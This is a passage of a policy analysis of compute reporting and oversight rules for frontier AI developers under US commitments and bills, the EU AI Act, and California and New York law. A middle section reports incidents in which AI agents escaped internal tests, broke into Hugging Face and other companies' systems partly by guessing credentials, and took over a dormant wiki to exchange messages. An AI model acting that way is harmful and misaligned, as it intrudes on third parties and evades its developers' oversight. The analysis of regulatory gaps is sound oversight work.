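On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further voluntary agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that it calls for internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review how well the controls work. The White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

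Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It first told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehaved, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) identified this as the incident that prompted the action. The request therefore covers some work inside companies, but only after someone has noticed something go wrong.

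In December the six companies agreed on dates for their commitments, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to set minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments do not mention computing power, but an auditor who wanted to know how a company used its newest models could reasonably ask for its computing records.

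### Bills in Congress

Binding duties would need a new law or another use of existing powers. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. Several bills would nevertheless impose duties on developers, but differ in how they select models and when the duties begin.

Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July 2026, selects models by their abilities. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition is close to the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model but has no minimum number of parameters. Developers would have to register such models and give the NSA their weights and runtime details at least 21 days before introducing them into interstate or foreign commerce,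 according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day that an unregistered or undisclosed model remained available.

A model's weights would reveal far more about it than a count of operations would. But the duty to hand them over depends on the model entering commerce, and the section that creates the duty concerns testing "prior to public release". The duty would probably not cover a model that never left the company.

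In September, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards, and would set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Senate had scheduled no committee vote by early October. Mills mentions no duty to report computing power or internal use, though the board might be able to require such reports if the bill gave it broad enough powers.

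In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte has put forward two measures. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is federal oversight of both "the development and deployment" of frontier AI. This wording leaves more room for duties before release than Warner's July bill does. His earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has a title on governing frontier AI and would also override state laws on AI development for three years. The Congressional Research Service describes its contents as transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing, which differ from compute reports.

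Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, predates all of these and comes closest to restoring the old threshold. It applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn contains a similar compulsory evaluation programme. Developers would have to count their training compute to know whether Hawley's bill applied to them, but the threshold would select systems for testing and would not by itself make developers account for everything else their chips had done.

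## What must developers document about training compute under the EU AI Act?

Unlike the American reporting duty, the European Union's duties are in a statute, the AI Act of 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

The EU AI Act imposes two duties concerning training compute, which people often confuse. A developer must keep a technical file on every general-purpose model it places on the EU market, but must show it to officials only if they ask. If training a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also notify the Commission without being asked.

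### What developers keep, send and publish

*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to keep a file on the model. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include the computing resources used to train the model (for example, the number of operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The file also covers the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A developer that doesn't know how much energy a model used may estimate it from the computing resources used, in which case the energy figure adds no independent information.

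The developer must keep the file up to date and, on request, give it to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The documentation duty applies even to quite small models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess is not covered, however much computing power its training used.

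*Article 52*, also published by the European Commission, covers notification. The notice must show that the model meets the condition. Under the guidelines, this mainly means giving the estimated number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describing how the developer estimated it. The developer doesn't have to list its chips or say where they are.

| Information | Who produces it | Who receives it |
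|---|---|---|
| Technical file, with training compute, training time and energy use | Developers of general-purpose models, apart from exempt open-source ones | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Notice that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations | The model's developer | The Commission, within two weeks |
| Summary of the content used for training | Every developer of a general-purpose model | The public |
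| List of models with systemic risk | The Commission | The public |

Neither public document has to contain a compute figure. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate technical description, and the Commission's guidelines allow for cases where these companies have not been told the model's training compute.

### The Code of Practice's form

A developer can show that its documentation is adequate by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission and the member states have accepted it as a way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A company that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

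The Model Documentation Form in the code's Transparency chapter turns the short list in Annex XI into fields to fill in. Under computing resources, the developer enters the training time in calendar days and in hardware days, which are the number of chips of each type multiplied by the days they ran. It also enters the number of operations used for training and how it calculated that number. Under energy, it enters the megawatt-hours used in training and the computation the finished model needs for a sample task. Companies that sign the code keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release.

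Hardware days are probably the most useful of these entries for compute accounting, because a cluster's capacity can be measured in the same unit. A run on 16,000 H100 chips for 65 days would appear as about 1.04 million H100-days. An official could calculate what share of the company's chip time each declared model had used if they knew how many chips the company had, but companies do not have to report that total on the form. The inference entry is based on a sample task, not on how much inference the company ran, so a year of heavy internal use would not change it.

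### Which operations count

The 10^25 threshold applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the Act's interpretation, extends this to activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission therefore wants developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Every operation counts equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

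The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and to include any further training by the same developer, or on its behalf, even after release. This closes the gap in BIS's proposed threshold, which applied to each training run separately, because a developer gains nothing by splitting up the work.

Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one, if that data is not publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total.

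Erben and colleagues had advised leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, so that a company making its own data would be no worse off than one buying it. They would still count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game Go by playing against itself. Producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it only about 10^11, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

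The difference can determine whether a developer has to notify. Suppose a developer trains a 200-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. It then has another model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens of reusable text, keeps the best trillion, and fine-tunes the first model on them.

| Job | Operations | Commission's rules | Erben and colleagues' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long run | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
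| Writing 10 trillion tokens | 4.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Left out |
| Fine-tuning on the best trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out |
| Safety tests | 0.2 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out |
| Total that counts | | 1.24 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |

The developer used 1.56 × 10^25 operations in total, so it must notify under the Commission's rules, though it would not have to under the study's advice. A per-run threshold of 10^25 would not have covered the model either, since neither training run comes close to it. The Commission's choice follows the recital and makes it harder to stay under the threshold by moving work from training into data generation.

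The exclusions matter more for internal work. The Commission does not count compute used for model evaluations, red-team tests, failed experiments in making synthetic data, or research that helped the model only through what people learned from it. It also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score another model's answers during training. Epoch AI estimates that only a small share of research compute goes to final training runs, which suggests that the excluded work could be very large.

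A developer also need not count the training of a "parent" model when it distils that model, that is, trains a smaller model to imitate it. A company could train an enormous model, keep it for its own staff, and sell only the smaller one. The smaller model's total would omit the parent's training, which Casper, Bailey and Schreier would have included. Whether the parent needs its own file and notice depends on whether the Act covers it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

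### A margin of 30%

The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure, whichever method a developer uses to estimate training compute. The developer must record its assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, when nobody knows exactly how the run will go, but it means a model can be reported below the 10^25 FLOP threshold when its true compute is above it. For example, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable if the true figure is as high as 1.04 × 10^25.

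The permitted margin of error is far too wide for the reported total to reveal a small secret project. If an insider spent 10^24 operations fine-tuning a model that had taken 3.6 × 10^25 to train, the company's total would rise by less than 3%. The cumulative rule requires the company to count that job, but an honest estimate that left it out would still be well within that margin.

### When another company modifies the model

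Many companies fine-tune models that somebody else developed. The Act does not specify when such a company takes on the legal duties of the modified model's "provider", so the European Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, a company would become the provider by using more than 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it.

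If the modifying company doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that modifies a very large model therefore faces a stricter test if it cannot determine how much compute was used to train the original.

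A company that meets the test must document only its own modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test and called it mainly forward-looking. The test does not apply to a developer's staff or contractors, because the training they do counts as part of the original model.

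### When a developer knows

A developer must give notice "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or it becomes known that it will. A company planning a training run that costs many millions of dollars learns gradually that the model will pass the threshold, and Erben and colleagues describe six points at which the company might be said to know.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
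|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate size, the most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested architecture and training settings |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips set aside for the run |
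| Start of training | First day | Actual use of the chips so far |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | The final total |

The study recommends that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to training. By then the company has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the computing power. An earlier estimate could change with the plan, and waiting until training starts would leave the regulator no chance to prepare. The drawback is that the regulator gets only a short warning, and the study is inconsistent about how short. Its summary puts the decision on allocating compute three to four weeks before training, which is earlier than in its detailed timetable.

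Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission if the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking their compute use for as long as the model is in development or on the market, in case later training takes the total past the threshold.

The two-week limit can leave little advance warning of a training run. If a developer commits its chips five days before a run, it has until the ninth day of training to notify. The example cluster of 100,000 chips would complete 3 × 10^25 operations in less than nine days, so a notice could meet the two-week deadline and still arrive after the run had finished. The requirement to notify "without delay" is meant to prevent this, but it is harder to apply than a fixed deadline.

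Using a commitment point also assumes that training happens in separate runs. Some developers may move to continuous training, where total compute gradually rises as they keep updating a model. In that case, the study suggests that developers give notice when they commit to a training programme that they expect to pass the threshold within a set period.

Erben and colleagues proposed that developers follow the first notice with a fuller submission when training ended and another when the model was final. They also wanted the first notice to include the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the planned duration. The Commission did not require these details in the notice. Article 52 contains no routine follow-up, so the only figure the Commission receives automatically may be a forecast. The actual total should be in the technical file, which officials have to request.

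Developers that were already training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025 had to notify the Commission within two weeks. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules.

### Contesting the classification

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer can dispute this, but must send its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. It may rely on benchmark results, or on forecast results if the model does not exist yet. The European Commission strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, parameter count and training techniques. A developer that contests the classification may therefore disclose much more than one that accepts it.

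A developer cannot escape the classification by promising filters or other safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses. The better argument is that other models have surpassed its own, since the Commission does not regard "most advanced" as a fixed level. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a model just above 10^25 has a better case than one at 10^26.

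The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider six months after the designation, and every six months after that, if it gives new reasons.

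### Has the threshold changed?

*Article 51* requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this without proposing new legislation by adopting a delegated act, a measure it issues under powers granted in the main law.

Pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold began early. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, because 10^25 would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would overwhelm the regulator. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which mainly shows how uncertain the forecasts were. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission has described the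 threshold as under review. In April 2026 it had still not committed to changing it, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

The AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, did not change these duties. The Commission's version of the Act as at 27 July 2026 marks every passage the Omnibus altered, and none are in Articles 51, 52 or 53. The threshold in that version is still 10^25.

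The Omnibus changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mostly bought itself time.

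If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26, developers of closed models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to notify it, but would still have to keep a record of their training compute. Developers of open-source models in that range would not have to do either, unless the Commission designated their models individually.

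## Do the rules reach work that stays inside the company?

The rules reach some internal work. The American reporting duty depended on the size of a training run or a cluster, so it covered models that would never leave the company. The EU's duties depend on whether a developer places a model on the European market, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes a model that only staff use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, expressly covers internal use, but it requires developers to report risks rather than computing power.

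### Five cases

The table shows how these rules would apply to five jobs at a hypothetical large developer. The company sells other models in Europe, has annual revenue above $500 million, and builds models capable enough to count as "dual-use" under the 2023 order. "Half the threshold" means 5 × 10^25 operations, half the 10^26 threshold that the American rules share.

| Case | 2023 order | BIS's proposed rule | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
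|---|---|---|---|---|
| New run just over 10^26, for a model never meant for release | Report | Report, up to six months ahead | Disputed | No notice of the run, but a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk |
| Retraining an existing model with 10^24 operations | Report if the model's total is over 10^26 | No notice, though BIS could ask | Update the technical file if the company sells the model | No notice |
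| Running an unreleased model for a few staff | No report of the use | No notice, though BIS could ask | Depends on what the staff do with it | A summary, if the company assessed the risk |
| Buying a second large cluster | Report | Report, up to six months ahead | Nothing | Nothing |
| Secret run at half the threshold | Nothing, unless it takes a model's total over 10^26 | Nothing | Over the EU threshold, but disputed if the company never sells the model | Nothing, unless it takes a model's total over 10^26 |

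The regimes differ most on the new run. Neither the order nor the BIS proposal made reporting depend on release, so a company could not have avoided reporting by calling the model a research tool. The run is ten times the EU's threshold for notification, but the company may not have to notify anyone there. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it plans to release the model, but the law doesn't require it to announce the run.

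An insider might need a retraining job of about 10^24 operations to change how a model behaves, and the example cluster of 100,000 chips could finish it overnight. The order required developers of a dual-use model to report any continuing training, so this job counted if the model was already large enough. The job was far too small to require a notice under the BIS proposal. However, BIS's explanation of the proposal in the Federal Register said the quarterly reports covered "additions, updates, or changes" to a company's earlier reports, which could include retraining a known model. The text of the proposed rule required notice only of new activities above the thresholds, and companies would probably have followed the text.

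The American and EU thresholds both measure training compute, so inference for staff doesn't count toward either, however much of it there is. The exception is inference that generates training data, which the EU counts.

Internal misuse may use little compute anyway. Suppose 20 employees each run 100 copies of an unreleased model with 400 billion parameters continuously for 30 days, and each copy processes 50 tokens a second. Together they use 8 × 10^16 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^23 in the month, which is 0.2% of the American threshold. At 10% utilisation, the work would occupy about 800 of the cluster's 100,000 chips. Because 2,000 copies of an advanced model could do a great deal of harm in a month with so little compute, lowering the thresholds would be a poor way to find this kind of misuse.

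Once a company had given notice, BIS's power to ask about other national security concerns would have been a better tool. BIS could have asked which employees used unreleased models, for what purpose, and on how many chips. A developer that planned a 58-day run starting on 1 December, for example, would have had to include it in its July, October and January notices, giving BIS a chance to ask in three quarters out of four. But BIS would have had to think of the question, and nothing in the proposal suggests that it had insiders in mind.

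The second cluster is the only case that the American rules handled well and the others don't handle at all. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report the chips they own. The hardware entries on the EU Code of Practice's form cover only chips that trained a declared model, so a cluster used only to run experiments or serve models to staff would not appear.

Even the American rules left out smaller clusters. A company with three separate clusters, each with a peak speed of 6 × 10^19 operations a second, would have had nothing to report, although their combined capacity was nearly twice the threshold. A per-cluster threshold makes sense for training, which needs many chips on one fast network. It makes less sense for running models, because each copy needs only a few machines, and the 800 chips in the example could be anywhere.

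The run at half the American threshold would take the example cluster about two weeks. The American rules required no report for a run of that size on a new model, so the company could keep it secret from the government without lying. The run is five times the EU's notification threshold, so the company would have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell the model. A run of 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, would take a day and a half and require no notice.

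### Models that nobody sells in Europe

The difficulty in the EU comes from the Act's definitions, which the European Commission sets out in its guidelines. The Act's duties fall on a "provider", someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the Union for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they place them on the market. A company that trains a model only for its own staff doesn't supply it to anyone else, so on a plain reading it has no duties under the Act for that model.

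Recital 97 of the Act has two sentences on internal use that are hard to reconcile. The first exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Any model worth misusing would probably have systemic risk.

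The second sentence could mean that the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, so a developer must notify the Commission of a very large model even if it never sells it. Or the "relevant" obligations could be only those that apply once a model is on the market. The second reading is legally safer, because a recital can help interpret the Act's articles but can't add duties to them. The first reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a dangerous model can cause harm even if it is only used in-house.

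The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the company could not serve its customers without that use, or if the use affects the rights of people in the Union. Each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

This test would produce some odd results because it depends on how staff use a model. If a developer's staff use an unreleased model to write and repair the software behind its public chatbot, the model is arguably essential to a service, and the company would need a technical file for it. If they use the same model only for research on its successor, the company has a good argument that it doesn't need the file. If an executive uses it to spy on European journalists, the model comes within the Act because that use affects people's rights, but the executive is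 very unlikely to notify the Commission. A regulator would need to know what staff did with the model before it could say whether the Act applied, and a record of internal workloads would supply that information.

The Commission views a model's lifecycle broadly, starting with the large pre-training run, and a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout it. Later training by the same developer does not create a new model. So if a company sells a model and keeps a specially trained version for its staff, the Commission still considers the staff version the same model.

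The Act therefore covers a small internal change to a model on sale more firmly than an enormous new model used only inside the company. A model that the developer intends to sell but has not yet released falls between the two. The developer may have to notify the Commission of it before training ends, and under the Commission's view of the lifecycle, the risk duties would also apply while only staff can use it. But a developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it hadn't decided whether to sell the model, and the guidelines do not specify how long it can remain undecided.

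### The dispute over escaped agents

These questions became urgent in the summer of 2026. Internal model tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all affected outsiders. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a test, partly by guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

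The Commission has given several explanations of why the Act might apply. In early September it told MLex (2026) that using a model internally, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Later that month it told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model".

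Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had sent them requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the Office's first requests to leading developers covered whether their models run in environments they cannot escape.

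Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official who gave Euronews a narrower account of the law. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

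These explanations have very different results for internal workloads. If internal use can itself place a model on the market, the Commission could ask about a model that never leaves the developer's servers. If the Act becomes enforceable only after an escape, it would not reach insiders who keep their work on the company's own machines. The official's version is easier to defend in court, because an attack on an outside company obviously affects the market, but under it the Commission would see almost no misuse inside a company.

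Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, rejects even the narrower version. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and he thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute disagrees. He told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The text gives him some support, because the exemption for research, testing and development expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. A developer could answer that it never chose to test in the real world.

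Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He traced the problem to the Act's origins as product legislation, which assumes that a company decides when its product reaches the market. Under the EU's separate law on product liability, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without the manufacturer's consent. Gori asked whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

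Lawmakers who negotiated the Act disagree about whether it needs changing. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, believes the Commission already has the legal powers but needs resources and political support. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who also worked on the Act, said the Commission's promise to look at each case "is not enough for legal certainty". He would amend the Act if the exemption for testing proves as broad as some fear. He told MLex that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, which can be well before a public launch.

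Scannell's reading fits the definitions better, since a model that breaks into a company has not been supplied to it commercially. But the Hugging Face case may not settle whether the Act covers internal models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke Into Hugging Face* notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore already had duties for that model, and the Commission could base its case on it without deciding whether the Act covers the other, which OpenAI said was chiefly responsible. OpenAI described that one as an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Herbosch also considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

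OpenAI did notify the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. A company may report to be safe or because a model on sale was involved, so the notification doesn't amount to admitting that the Act covers testing. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

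News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and exchanged messages in roughly 18,000 posts. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesman had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may have a fairly narrow idea of which incidents are "serious" enough to report.

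Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what had happened on the wiki. According to Bot Mutiny, the Act's independent scientific advisers are also concerned that many incidents go unreported. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong, and nobody may ever notice if a model does exactly what a dishonest executive asks.

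### State laws on internal use

SB 53 avoids much of this argument because its main test does not depend on a sale. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting up the work.

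The duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists internal use of frontier models and the security of unreleased weights among the subjects the framework must cover. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model will get around oversight.

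The developer must then send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. A developer that chooses its own schedule must tell the office in writing. The office must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries, and the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill.

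Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the public reports that SB 53 requires with the EU's system of disclosure to regulators. SB 53's internal-use summaries are like the EU disclosures because they go only to the state. This makes it easier for a company to be candid about security weaknesses, but employees and outside researchers can't check the summaries against what they know.

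The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so the office learns only what the company chose to examine. This limits the summaries' use for detecting insiders, because a project that managers don't know about, or don't want to examine, would not appear in them.

The other limit comes from the definition of catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which is broad enough to include internal work. But it includes only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

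An executive who used an obedient model to gain political power might do none of these things. The executive would control the model, and a cyberattack they closely supervised would not be "without meaningful human oversight". A model with a hidden loyalty to a few staff fits a little better, because the developer as a whole would have lost control of it. Even so, a company could honestly report no catastrophic risk from internal use while ignoring the danger that its leaders might abuse the model.

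SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. From January 2027, the state office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about those incidents. The report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may learn nothing about them, even in aggregate. No company's summary appears to have become public, and outsiders can't easily tell who has filed one because the summaries are exempt from public records law.

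New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The earlier version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The final version keeps the 10^26 threshold but identifies large developers by revenue, with the same $500 million cutoff as SB 53, so they no longer need to add up their training costs.

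The amended act largely follows California's text, so it appears to include the same duty to summarise assessments of risk from internal use. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to file under it yet.

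Neither state requires developers to break down their computing power by workload. A large developer could comply fully with SB 53 without telling California how many chips it has, what share of them its staff use, or who runs the largest internal jobs. The developer needs to know a model's total training compute to tell whether the law applies to the model, but it doesn't have to report that figure to the state.

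## Can a regulator tell whether a compute report is true and complete?

A regulator could probably catch a developer that declares only a tenth of the computing power it used. It would struggle to catch one that declares half, and it has almost no way yet to find a small job that the developer left out of its report.

A compute report can fail in two ways. The developer may declare a training run but understate its size, perhaps to stay below a threshold, or never declare the run. Erben and colleagues describe seven methods that a European regulator could use against one or both of these failures.

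| Method | What the regulator needs | Understated run | Undeclared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | The developer's figures on its model, data, chips and energy | Catches large gaps | No help |
| Cloud companies' records | Chips rented, hours and activity | Sets an upper limit | Only if cloud companies report every large job |
| Identifying large cloud customers | Customers' names, owners and purposes | No help | Shows who could have done it |
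| Mapping clusters | Sizes, locations and owners | No help | Shows who could have done it |
| Judging compute from performance | The finished model or its test scores | Rough check | Only if the regulator can test the model |
| Whistleblowers | An employee who knows and will speak | Yes | Yes |
| Logging built into chips | Secure logs from the chips | Yes, once the technology exists | Yes, once the technology exists |

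### Comparing estimates

The easiest check is to have the developer estimate a run's training compute twice, once from the size of the model and its data and once from the chips used, and compare the results. The regulator can add a third estimate by using metered energy use to work out how long the chips ran. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the AI Act already lets the regulator request the inputs. They would treat a mismatch of more than 10 times as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, so a small mismatch does not show non-compliance.

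Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The developer reports only 10 trillion tokens in its technical file, so the size formula gives 0.9 × 10^25, just under the European threshold. The run used 16,000 H100 chips for about 33 days. An official who assumes 40% utilisation gets 1.8 × 10^25 from the hardware formula and asks about the difference.

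The developer replies that its chips achieved only 20%. That is poor but within the usual range for training, and it lowers the hardware estimate to 0.9 × 10^25 too. From the estimates alone, the official can't tell this developer from an honest one with badly tuned software, even though only the first has crossed the threshold. The mismatch would reach a factor of 10 only if the true figure were 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. The Commission allows developers a 30% error, and this check is far too coarse to detect a difference that small.

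The official could ask for more detailed justification, such as records of chip utilisation. But the developer would supply those too, and a company willing to falsify one figure can adjust the others to match. Erben and colleagues accept that the method cannot detect outright fraud, because detecting it would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

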